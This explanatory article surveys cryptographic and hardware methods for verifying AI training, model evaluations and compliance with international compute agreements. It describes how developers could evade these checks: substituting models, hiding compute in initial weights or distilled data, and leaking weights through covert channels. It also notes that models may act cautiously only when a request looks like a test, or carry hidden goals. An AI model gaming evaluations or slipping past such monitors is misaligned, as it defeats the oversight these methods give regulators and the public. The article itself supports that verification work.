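Another unsolved problem is matching the traffic between graphics cards to the training record. The software that moves this data can split the same table of numbers into messages in different ways, depending on its settings, and some messages contain only partial sums. The auditor therefore needs a fixed rule for finding a given value, such as 0.75, in the recorded bytes.

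### Checking floating-point arithmetic

Here, the zkVM is meant to check the floating-point calculation that the graphics cards carried out, including each rounding, whereas the proofs of inference in FlashProve and Sable use an integer version of the model.

A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000. To prove that rounding down is correct, the prover can write 1,004 as 100 × 10 + 4 and show that the remainder, 4, is less than half of 10. Graphics cards work in binary, but the principle is the same. The zkVM splits each number into a sign, an exponent and significant digits, all of which are whole numbers that fit into equations over a finite field. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 equations.

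The shortcut that proofs of inference use to check matrix products doesn't work when the arithmetic involves rounding. It adds the numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result, so a correct product could fail the check.

The zkVM instead recalculates randomly chosen table entries. If it checks 4,605 of them, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the table is about 10^−20. An error in a single entry would probably go undetected unless it also changed a value that another check covers.

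### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on a run like that of Llama 3.1 with a budget of $100 million. They put the trainer's extra cost during training at about 2% to 10%:

| Part of the trainer's cost | Estimated share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Making the run repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% |

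The estimate for repeatability comes from a test on a much smaller model, Llama 7B, using eight H100 graphics cards. The slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Nobody has measured the overhead of the whole design. The hashing figure depends on software that the team has yet to optimise.

One copy of Llama 3.1's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a trainer that kept a copy from every step of a 100,000-step run would need 81,000 terabytes of storage. The trainer could instead save occasional copies and, when the auditor asks about a step, repeat the training from the last copy saved before it. Otherwise, the auditor has to sample steps from each group before the trainer deletes that group's weights.

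The 2% to 10% does not include making the proofs. The team estimates that proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics cards and cost about $14,000. They suggest combining 10,000 very small checks, 600 larger ones and 10 full steps, which would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

The price is this low because most of the run goes unproved. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million. Proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, even though the zkVM would still check only samples within each step.

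As with any spot check, rare cheating is hard to catch. If one training step in 100,000 is false, checking 1,000 at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. That may be acceptable for verifying a limit on total computing, since exceeding the limit by a wide margin takes many extra operations. It is less reassuring for a claim that the trainer never used a particular forbidden text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the guarantee as "detection-grade, not universal".

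They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for chips designed for verification. Their schedule depends on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic, which they say nobody has done for a full language model. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a model with only a million weights.

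Hardware faults could also make an honest trainer fail verification. Graphics cards occasionally flip a bit of data without reporting an error, and the team expects roughly 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. A dishonest trainer might try to pass off deliberate changes as faults, and the team does not yet have a test that reliably distinguishes the two.

### Catching hidden computing in a watched run

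Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens but declares only 4 trillion. Training on the declared tokens would take 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain how an auditor could catch the false declaration.

The specification determines which committed data each step should use. About 74% of the actual steps would use data outside the declared collection. Four random checks of the input data would therefore have about a 99.6% chance of catching the developer.

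The developer could try to hide the excess in other ways. If it trained on the declared data several times, the run would need more steps, and the taps would record more exchanges than the hash chain contains. If it used a model with wider layers, the committed table of weights would have the wrong shape. If it added layers, they would break the links between the committed layers and change the traffic.

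The researchers estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000. A computing limit is therefore cheaper to verify than most other claims about training. But counting steps from the traffic works only if the servers communicate at every step. If each server trained separately for long periods and shared its results only occasionally, it would be much harder to estimate the amount of work from the number of exchanges.

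### Traffic inside a server

The taps cannot capture traffic between graphics cards in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a trusted execution environment, a protected part of each card, could sign hashes of that traffic. They acknowledge that current products lack the necessary interface and are too slow.

No one could hide a run of this size on a single server. The team assumes that Llama 3.1 took about ten million graphics-card hours. At that rate, a server with eight cards would need almost 38 years to reach 10^25 operations. The gap matters more for claims about procedure, because the auditor has no independent record of much of the calculation. It could also matter for claims about computing if many servers did extra work between their recorded exchanges.

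Repeatability is also harder to achieve inside a server, because when graphics cards share one matrix calculation, the order in which they add the results can vary. In the team's tests, the settings that fixed this order reduced data transfer speed by 64% to 89%. The team proposes special software for these transfers and expects a much smaller effect on total training time, because the cards can calculate while they transfer data.

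Training across several data centres would be harder still to verify, because different organisations may control the cables and the auditor would have to combine their records. The team leaves this as an open problem.

### Mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning

Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which the basic design does not cover. The specification of a dense model determines every operation in advance, but a mixture of experts chooses among its smaller networks as it runs.

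Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit to its choice of networks at every step and prove that it picked those with the highest scores, using a fixed rule to settle ties. The computation needed for a proof would then depend mainly on the networks in use, so a large mixture could require much less than a dense model of the same total size. But nobody has worked out the complete method for sampling these choices or matching them to the traffic.

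In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data does not exist before the run, so the trainer cannot commit to it in advance.

The team proposes committing to the random seeds instead. With the same weights and seed, the model must produce the same answers, which the trainer can then prove. If another model assigns the scores, the auditor also needs a record of how that model was trained. The team therefore suggests starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can check whether an answer is right.

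This extension is plausible but substantial. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve their best models. A limit on total computing would also have to count the computing used to write and score answers, including answers that the training later discards.

### Runs that were never declared

A trainer can avoid all these checks by using machines the auditor does not know about. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse hidden computing only in a run the auditor is watching. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, which calls for evidence from sources such as power measurements, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

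A developer could also hide an undeclared training run in the initial weights of a monitored one. Suppose it secretly uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, then presents the resulting weights as the starting point of a new run. It commits to these weights, trains for a few more steps and proves that the new run stayed below the limit. Every calculation in the proof could be correct, even though the proof leaves out the earlier training.

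The main security result does not rule this out, because it shows only that the run started from the committed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a later upgrade that would verify where those weights came from. The two sides could, for example, use an exact rule to derive the initial weights from a public random number. The trainer could not then insert weights from an earlier run.

Training data can also contain the results of undisclosed computation. A developer could train a large model in secret, have it write millions of texts, and commit to those texts as the training data for a smaller model. A proof would show that the smaller model was trained on those texts, but not how much computation went into producing them.

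### A score does not establish a history

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving only the finished model's score. Their October 2026 system, zkLLMPoT, is nevertheless called a "proof of training". It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a way of scoring the model and an acceptable range.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor pick the test texts and send them to the trainer, who can no longer adjust the weights to them.
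4. The trainer runs the model and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score on those texts.

The usual score is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next. If it gives the next two tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the average loss is (−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25)/2, or about 1.04. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra training on biomedical texts reduced the loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could use a difference of this size to check a claim that a model had improved at predicting biomedical texts.

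Since the proof contains no training steps, it takes the same amount of computation however many steps the training took. For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues put the proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The researchers got these figures by adding up the times for separate operations, which they tested on artificial numbers, and did not run complete proofs for real models.

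Such a proof takes little computation, but it does not show how the model was trained. Suppose three companies hold identical weights. One trained the model on licensed texts, one trained it on pirated texts, and one stole the finished file. All three could commit to the weights and prove the same score. Liang and colleagues say explicitly that their certificate does not guarantee provenance.

The system can also prove that the model scores higher than an earlier committed version. But the trainer could have achieved the higher score with any data or procedure, or replaced the earlier version with somebody else's model.

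An unusually low loss on a particular text can be a clue that a model trained on it, because the model may have memorised it. A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor verify the exact loss without seeing the weights. The auditor would still have to judge whether the text was in the training data, since the model might have learned it from quotations elsewhere. A higher loss would not rule the text out either, because a model might train on a text without memorising it.

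A developer that wanted to prove both a model's training history and its test score would have to show that the two proofs concern the same weights. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues records 16-bit floating-point weights, whereas zkLLMPoT tests an integer copy. The developer would therefore need to prove that it made the copy from the final weights of the recorded run, using an agreed rounding rule.

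## Proving that a secret AI model passed a test

A developer can prove a model's test score without proving anything about its training. Buyers and regulators often rely on such scores, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests properly while the weights are secret. The developer could invent a result, or test one model and sell another. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical vendor that trains a cautious version of its model, publishes that version's safety results, and then serves customers a less cautious version that performs better.

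### A certificate for a score

Their system has five steps:

1. **Setup.** The developer turns the model into a circuit and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. **Test.** It runs the model on a set of test questions.
3. **Proof.** For each question, it makes a zkSNARK showing that weights with this hash give this answer.
4. **Score.** It combines the proofs into a certificate for the whole test.
5. **Challenge.** A customer can later pick an answer the service gave and demand a proof that it came from weights with the same hash.

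The simplest certificate is the full set of proofs, from which anyone can count the correct answers. But this reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead publish a single proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. Outsiders then can't see where the model does worse. For example, a face recognition system that is 95% accurate overall might be 99% accurate for men but only 91% accurate for women.

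South and colleagues tried the system on models of several kinds:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one answer | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 megabytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 gigabytes |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 16 gigabytes |
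| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

Checking any of these proofs took less than three seconds. South and colleagues found that the main limit was the size of the proving key, a file that the prover has to hold in memory. nanoGPT was the hardest to prove because its circuit has almost five times as many equations as the image generator's, even though the image generator has four times as many weights. Each token needs its own proof, so a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days to prove on one machine.

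Challenges let a service answer customers immediately and prove only the answers they challenge. A valid proof shows that the provider has the tested weights and that those weights produce the answer. It does not show that the provider used them when it first answered, since a cheaper model might have given the same answer. If the two models agree on 90% of questions, a provider using the cheaper one would pass 20 random challenges about 12% of the time, and 50 challenges about 0.5% of the time.

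### A larger test at FlashProve's speed

Anthropic's FlashProve would make such a test far quicker. Suppose an evaluator sets 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question is 1,024 tokens long, including instructions and worked examples, and the model answers with one letter. This format suits FlashProve because its default rule checks only one generated token.

- **Proving.** At 110 tokens per second on one H100, the 1,024,000 tokens take about 9,300 seconds, or 2.6 hours.
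- **Storage.** At 19 megabytes each, the proofs fill 19 gigabytes.
- **Checking.** At 17 seconds each, checking them one after another takes 4.7 hours.

These figures are calculated from FlashProve's published rates, and nobody has reported running such a test. They apply to a model with 400 billion weights, more than a million times as many as nanoGPT.

The proved score would still be an estimate. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool and the model gets 94% of them right, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points either way. To halve that margin, the evaluator would need four times as many questions, which would take over ten hours to prove and produce 76 gigabytes of proofs.

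A developer could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose it committed to 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 94%, and tested each on its own random set of questions. The best version would score about 95.4% on average, and the developer could publish only the proof of that score. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested.

The score would also be that of FlashProve's integer version of the model, and the ordinary model might score differently. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2% on school mathematics, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary model. The integer version also began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while the ordinary model did so 92 times.

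### Audits of hidden data

Some questions concern the training data as well as the finished model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system designed for both. The developer first commits to the data and the weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. A public source of randomness determines the order of the training examples, because a trainer who chooses the order can make a model behave differently on particular inputs without anyone noticing.

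An outsider can then propose an audit, which is any program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs it and publishes the result with a proof, but nothing else. The team tried four audits on small image classifiers and a film recommender, and estimated what the proofs would cost on rented computers:

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly the system ranks one film compared with others | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
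| Copyright | That no training image closely resembles a rights holder's image | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Statistics about the groups represented in the data | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations would change after different training | $8,456 |

The counterfactual audit costs the most because the developer has to prove two training runs. The copyright and demographic audits cost about 10 cents for each of the 1,020 training images. Proving an image classifier's training adds at least $282 if its accuracy must stay within 1% of normal.

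ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against data tampering before the commitment. A copied image would also pass the copyright audit if the agreed similarity measure did not detect it.

### Fairness and privacy

The $108 demographic audit mainly measured the cost of an audit rather than the fairness of a model. The team ran it on pictures of flowers, which have no demographic groups, because the amount of computation would be the same for pictures of people. In a real audit, the parties would also have to agree on how to assign people to groups and on what counts as fair.

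Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 applicants in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A model that approves exactly these 90 people meets a standard called equalized odds, which requires the two groups to have equal approval rates among those who would repay and among those who would not. But it approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other, so it violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates overall. The bank could prove either result in zero knowledge, but people would still have to decide which standard should apply.

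A developer can also prove that it followed a fairness rule during training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which does this for decision trees, models that reach a result through a series of simple questions. The system keeps both the tree and the training data secret. However, a tree that was fair on its training data may be unfair to new applicants who differ from the people in that data.

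Privacy claims can be harder to prove. Differential privacy, for example, guarantees that no single person's data can have much effect on the trained model. Developers usually provide it by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The finished weights do not show whether they did so, so a proof has to cover the training steps.

The proof also has to cover the source of the noise, because a developer who could choose the noise might add almost none, and a verifier who knew it could subtract it. To prevent both, the developer can commit to a secret random number, the verifier can then send another, and the training program can derive the noise from both numbers.

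### Using the proofs in an audit

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for making such proofs part of a company's routine work. Before an audit, the company's engineers record the audit's purpose, the model or data it concerns, the proof system they chose, and the weaknesses they accept in that system. The software then guides each audit through setup, the exchange of keys, proof and verification.

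In one example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The public statement includes a commitment to the model and the Merkle root of a set of approved inputs, so the bank cannot substitute another model or easier inputs.

In the team's tests of ZKMLOps on a desktop computer, proofs took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for a simple statistical model with 110 weights, depending on the proof system, and 0.7 seconds for a neural network with 7,800 weights. The framework's own processing accounted for 29% to 38% of the total time, but would be a smaller share for larger models.

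Scaramuzza and colleagues tested five image networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, and every proof took about 7.8 seconds. They explain that the software padded all five circuits to the same size. The equal times are still surprising, because the largest network does about 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. The team ran each test only once, so the result needs repeating.

With ZKMLOps, the bank could keep proving claims about the approved model while using a different one for its customers. The team acknowledges this gap and suggests adding a trusted execution environment, in which the chip signs a report of the software actually running.

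An evaluator could also run the whole test on such a chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work on these "attestable audits" and says that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. FlashProve and Sable have since produced proofs for models of that size, although only FlashProve's keep the weights secret. Protected chips still add much less computation. In older tests that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, image networks took at most about twice as long to run on them. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the weights or allow a false report.

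### Why a correct score may not mean a safe model

Suppose a developer proves that its model refused 94% of the dangerous requests in a test, and concludes that its product is safe enough to release. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The committed model gave these answers, and they add up to 94%.
2. The test measures the danger that matters.
3. The model would do as well on requests it did not see in training.
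4. The product behaves as the model did in the test.

The proof establishes only the first premise. South and colleagues concede that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and that a developer could train a poor model to do well on a particular test. Better procedures can only partly support the other premises.

A developer that chooses its own test can choose an easy one, so the verifier should choose the questions. The verifier could include requests from people who try to break the model's safeguards. Even then, a test can miss rare failures. A model that fails on 0.3% of requests has about a 5% chance of handling 1,000 random ones without a failure, yet it would fail about 3,000 times in a million requests. Customers may also make kinds of requests that the test didn't include.

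A developer can inflate a model's score by training it on the test questions. If the model has memorised the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 90% of the rest right, it scores 94% instead of 90%. To prevent this, the developer should commit to the weights before the verifier draws the questions, as in the zkLLMPoT system of Liang and colleagues. The questions must also be new, since a model may already have memorised an old public test. The developer has to see each question to make the proof and could train the next model on it, so the verifier needs new questions for that model. These measures prevent the model from memorising particular test questions, but the developer can still train it on similar ones and leave other weaknesses unfixed.

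Along with the weights, the developer should commit to the model's hidden instructions, its rule for choosing tokens, and any filters that block certain answers, since all of these affect what customers see. The commitment in Song's FlashProve-Next includes the instructions and the token rule. The first version of that design does not cover separate filter models, which would need their own commitments, or check whether information from outside tools is true. A customer may also connect the model to software that the evaluator never saw.

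A commitment prevents the developer from swapping models, but the committed model may still behave differently when a request looks like a test, for example by giving cautious answers only then. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, cars ran software that behaved differently during inspections, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that AI systems could do the same. Evaluators can make this harder by writing questions that resemble ordinary requests, or by challenging answers from real use with the customers' permission.

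### Claims that no program can check yet

Zero-knowledge proofs cannot establish some safety claims because nobody knows how to write a program that checks them. One such claim is that a model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token requests, far too many to test. A mathematical argument about the weights could in principle cover every request, but nobody has one for a large language model.

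The parties also need to define a harmful explanation. They could agree on a second AI model as the grader, commit to it, and prove that it rated at most 1% of the answers as harmful. This statement is checkable, but the grader may be wrong. If it misses a fifth of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, a model that gives 1.2% harmful answers would pass with a measured rate of 0.96%. The proof would also have to cover the grader's calculations, which adds to the computation required.

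It is harder still to state precisely the claim that a model has no hidden goals, or that it would behave well if it believed nobody was watching. Researchers can test for particular signs of deception, and a developer could prove the results of those tests. But there is no agreed measurement that would show that a model has no hidden goals.

Other claims depend on what people do with a model. To find out whether a model helps beginners carry out dangerous laboratory work, researchers might compare volunteers who use the model with volunteers who do not. A proof could show that the researchers calculated the published result correctly from signed records, but not that the volunteers were beginners or that the laboratory recorded their work honestly.

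## Using proofs in agreements between AI developers or states

Two developers might agree to serve only models that an outside body has assessed, or two states might agree not to train models above a certain size. Each side would want evidence that the other is complying, but neither would let the other read its weights, training data or customers' messages. A proof about one model's answers or test score would not be enough, because it does not cover what the developer does with the rest of its computers.

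### What the two sides need to check

The parties to an agreement first need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to find out, which is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could start doing this almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their report compares such visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties.

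Alternatively, servers around the world could check each chip's location by timing its signed replies to their requests. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the request came from at most 150 kilometres away. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can send the reply from another machine. A zero-knowledge proof could hide which registered chip had replied, but it could not show that the reply came from the chip itself rather than from another machine using its key.

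The two sides also need to know whether the owner uses the chips as declared. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its jobs and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares jobs that used 7 million. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours could perform about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. A hidden training run would need about 35 such months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

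Zero-knowledge proofs suit this kind of accounting. The developer could commit to the number of hours each job took and prove the total. For randomly chosen jobs, it could also prove that it ran the calculation recorded in the log. The other side would learn how many hours are unaccounted for, but not what the jobs were.

Finally, the two sides need to know whether anyone is using computers that are not on any list. Baker and colleagues split this into whether known data centres do anything they have not declared and whether hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist.

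### Why a proof cannot show that nothing is missing

A developer can validly prove that every chip on a committed list did only permitted work, even if it has another building full of unlisted chips. Similarly, a state can give valid proofs about the warheads it recorded while leaving others out. To detect the building, the verifier needs information from another source.

Inspectors could use manufacturers' sales records to check how many AI chips a country has. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, while only a few companies make the chips. If the records show that a million chips were sold to a country and inspectors can account for 985,000, the country has to explain the other 15,000. The parties could use a zero-knowledge proof to compare the manufacturers' list with the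 country's list without publishing either, but the proof would not show whether a manufacturer had left chips off its list.

The parties must also agree on which chips to cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, deals with specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could also be used to violate an agreement.

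Power readings alone are weak evidence that a site is doing only the work it declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a site could do without being detected from its power readings. Using measurements on A100 graphics cards, they found that in the worst case the readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the site's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. If the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, and the site was subject to other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%, which is equivalent to the work of 590 chips at a site with 10,000.

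Network taps have a similar limitation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on the link between a data centre and the outside world, but it explicitly excludes undeclared computers, since nobody can attach a tap to a building they do not know about.

Baker and colleagues therefore combine technical methods with methods that rely on people. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the methods that rely on people the most readily available, but these may fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal or good at lying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need the suspected country's permission from those,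 like intelligence gathering, that need little or none.

### Other ways to check declared work

When both sides know about the computers involved, there are simpler methods than zero-knowledge proofs, and the simplest is for an auditor to repeat some of the work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* estimates that scaling up an earlier zero-knowledge protocol for training would take about 40 times as long as its own auditing method and 10,000 times as much data. But the auditor has to see the information that a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret. Two companies might accept this under a contract with a firm they both trust, but rival states may not find anyone they both trust.

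Trusted execution environments are fast and don't need a human auditor, but Xia and colleagues note that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of its protected area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial though narrowing gap between the environments that protect cloud customers today and those that could resist a state with physical access to the chip. A state may also suspect that a rival's chipmakers would give their government the signing keys.

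The two sides could instead repeat the work in a sealed facility. In a scheme from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a developer first publishes hashes of its training records. Later it brings the real data, settings and weights into a computer cluster that both sides trust and repeats part of the training there. Only the verdict leaves the cluster. Shavit warns that cost affects whether developers comply, since a 1% surcharge on training would be much easier to accept than a 20% one. The main difficulty is building a cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

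### Comparing two copies

Another method needs only one honest party. Two servers run the same job and commit to every intermediate state. If their results differ, a referee compares their states halfway through to learn whether the error came before or after that point, then keeps halving the remaining steps in the same way. For a job with a million steps, the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find the first step where the servers differ, and reruns only that step.

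Xia and colleagues point out that a single provider cannot give this kind of evidence. If both servers cheat in the same way, the referee cannot detect it. Both servers also need the model, so a developer would have to give its weights to someone else. The method therefore suits public models better than models that rivals keep secret.

### Cheaper checks that catch most cheating

Two 2026 papers propose proofs that give weaker guarantees but need less computation. One of them, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The provider commits to every value it calculates while answering. The verifier then picks random paths from the answer back to the prompt, and the provider opens only the values along those paths.

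The check works because a different model usually produces clearly different intermediate values. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, several ways of faking these values failed. These results are encouraging but do not rule out a better attack. Each opened value also reveals something about the model's internal calculation to the verifier.

A single check may miss cheating, so the method works best for a service that answers many questions and faces a penalty if caught. If each check had a 5% chance of detecting a provider that always used the wrong model, 60 independent checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

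*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model without seeing the user's prompt. The user hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt, arranged so that they do not affect the answer. The provider returns the model's scores for every position, and the user compares those at the test positions with correct scores that a trusted party prepared beforehand. Because the provider cannot tell which tokens are tests, it has to run the right model on all of them.

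A 100-token prompt has 176,851 possible placements for the three test tokens, so a provider has almost no chance of guessing their positions. A provider that processed only a random half of the tokens would still pass about 12% of the time, so the user should check more than once.

The test scores clearly distinguished models. When Pal and colleagues reran the same model under different conditions, the scores differed by at most 10.9 on their measure. After one more training step, they differed by at least 471. Pal and colleagues tested small models, with up to 8 billion weights.

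The extra tokens take little computation, but hiding the prompt from the provider takes a lot. Even so, one version of the method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system Pal and colleagues compared it with. That comparison predates the much faster FlashProve. The method assumes that the model's weights are public, so it would not help two developers who want to keep their weights secret.

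| Method | What the two sides must trust | Who can learn the secrets | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | The auditor's honesty and security | The auditor | Repeating the work it checks |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip and its manufacturer | Nobody, unless the protection fails | Usually small |
| Sealed facility | The computers in the facility and its seals | Nobody outside, unless information leaks | Repeating a sample of the work |
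| Two copies and a referee | That at least one server is honest | Both servers | Running the job twice |
| Opened calculation paths | That a cheat cannot imitate the model's values | The verifier learns a few values | Milliseconds per answer |
| Hidden test tokens | The privacy method and whoever prepared the scores | The weights are already public | Mostly from hiding the prompt |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | Nobody, beyond what the statement reveals | 72 to 94 times the work proved, for FlashProve |

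### MIRI's design for states that do not trust each other's chips

A sealed facility seems to be the closest alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, since it can check secret models without showing them to the other side. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes how to build one without any chip that both sides trust. Cankaya invites readers to point out mistakes in the draft.

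Cankaya assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the world's best hackers. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any components, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore lets each side rely on its own small computers and has them check each other. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts that contain no logic, such as a fibre splitter, which can be just two strands of glass fused together.

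The system would work as follows:

1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and hashes it. The tap's functions are built into its hardware, so it has no software to attack.
2. A split fibre carries the hashes to both sides. The owner of the servers calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the traffic and records what each stretch of it contains, such as a customer's question or a file transfer.
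4. The verifier later picks hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
5. The owner feeds that traffic into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the calculation.
6. The computers check whether the work followed the rules, for example whether an approved model wrote the answer. They compare their verdicts, and only a short result in an agreed format leaves the room.

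A small trusted computer is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya would let it use a fast, untrusted AI chip, but give that chip only the inputs and not the answer the owner claims. Without that answer, the chip cannot fake a match.

The computers also have to reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya says they can do so if the owner records the type of hardware, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The service could therefore keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whereas FlashProve proves an integer version of the model.

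Hidden signals could still get past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks a realistic aim is to keep such signals below thousands of bits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights would take about 205 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters per second, enough to transmit the answers of a hidden model already on the servers. Cankaya suggests extra checks on the servers' memory, including filling it with random data to erase anything hidden there.

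### Why sealed re-execution comes first

Cankaya tentatively makes the sealed room "plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs "plan B", even though proofs would remove the most dangerous part of the sealed-room design. In the sealed room, the verifier's computers handle the owner's weights and customers' messages, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could deliberately return results that differ from the others', and each mismatch could signal one bit to the outside. With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier's computers would never receive the secrets.

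His reasons for waiting are practical. He wants a system that the parties can install within weeks or months, using existing equipment. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Zero-knowledge proofs still take far more computation than repeating the work, and proof systems for AI usually reveal the model's architecture. Reproducing floating-point rounding inside a proof is also an unsolved problem.

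The two plans use the same taps and committed records, so the parties could switch from the sealed room to proofs later. They could also use proofs to check old traffic that the owner has kept, so a state that cheats today would risk being caught by tests that do not exist yet.

Cankaya doesn't rule out using proofs sooner. He calculates what zkLLM could do for a fleet of 200,000 graphics cards that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the cards made proofs all day, they could check about 11,000 requests. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, he estimates that each proof would take ten times as long.

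At FlashProve's published speed of 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens in a day, almost as many as the 100 older cards in Cankaya's example. This calculation does not account for FlashProve's restrictions on the length and form of the answers.

If cheating on 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests goes undetected, that is almost five million requests a day. That may not matter for a rule against training new models, but it matters a great deal for a rule against helping anyone make a weapon. The verifier can check more samples if proofs take less computation, but it still has to decide how much undetected cheating it can accept.

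### Are the proofs too expensive?

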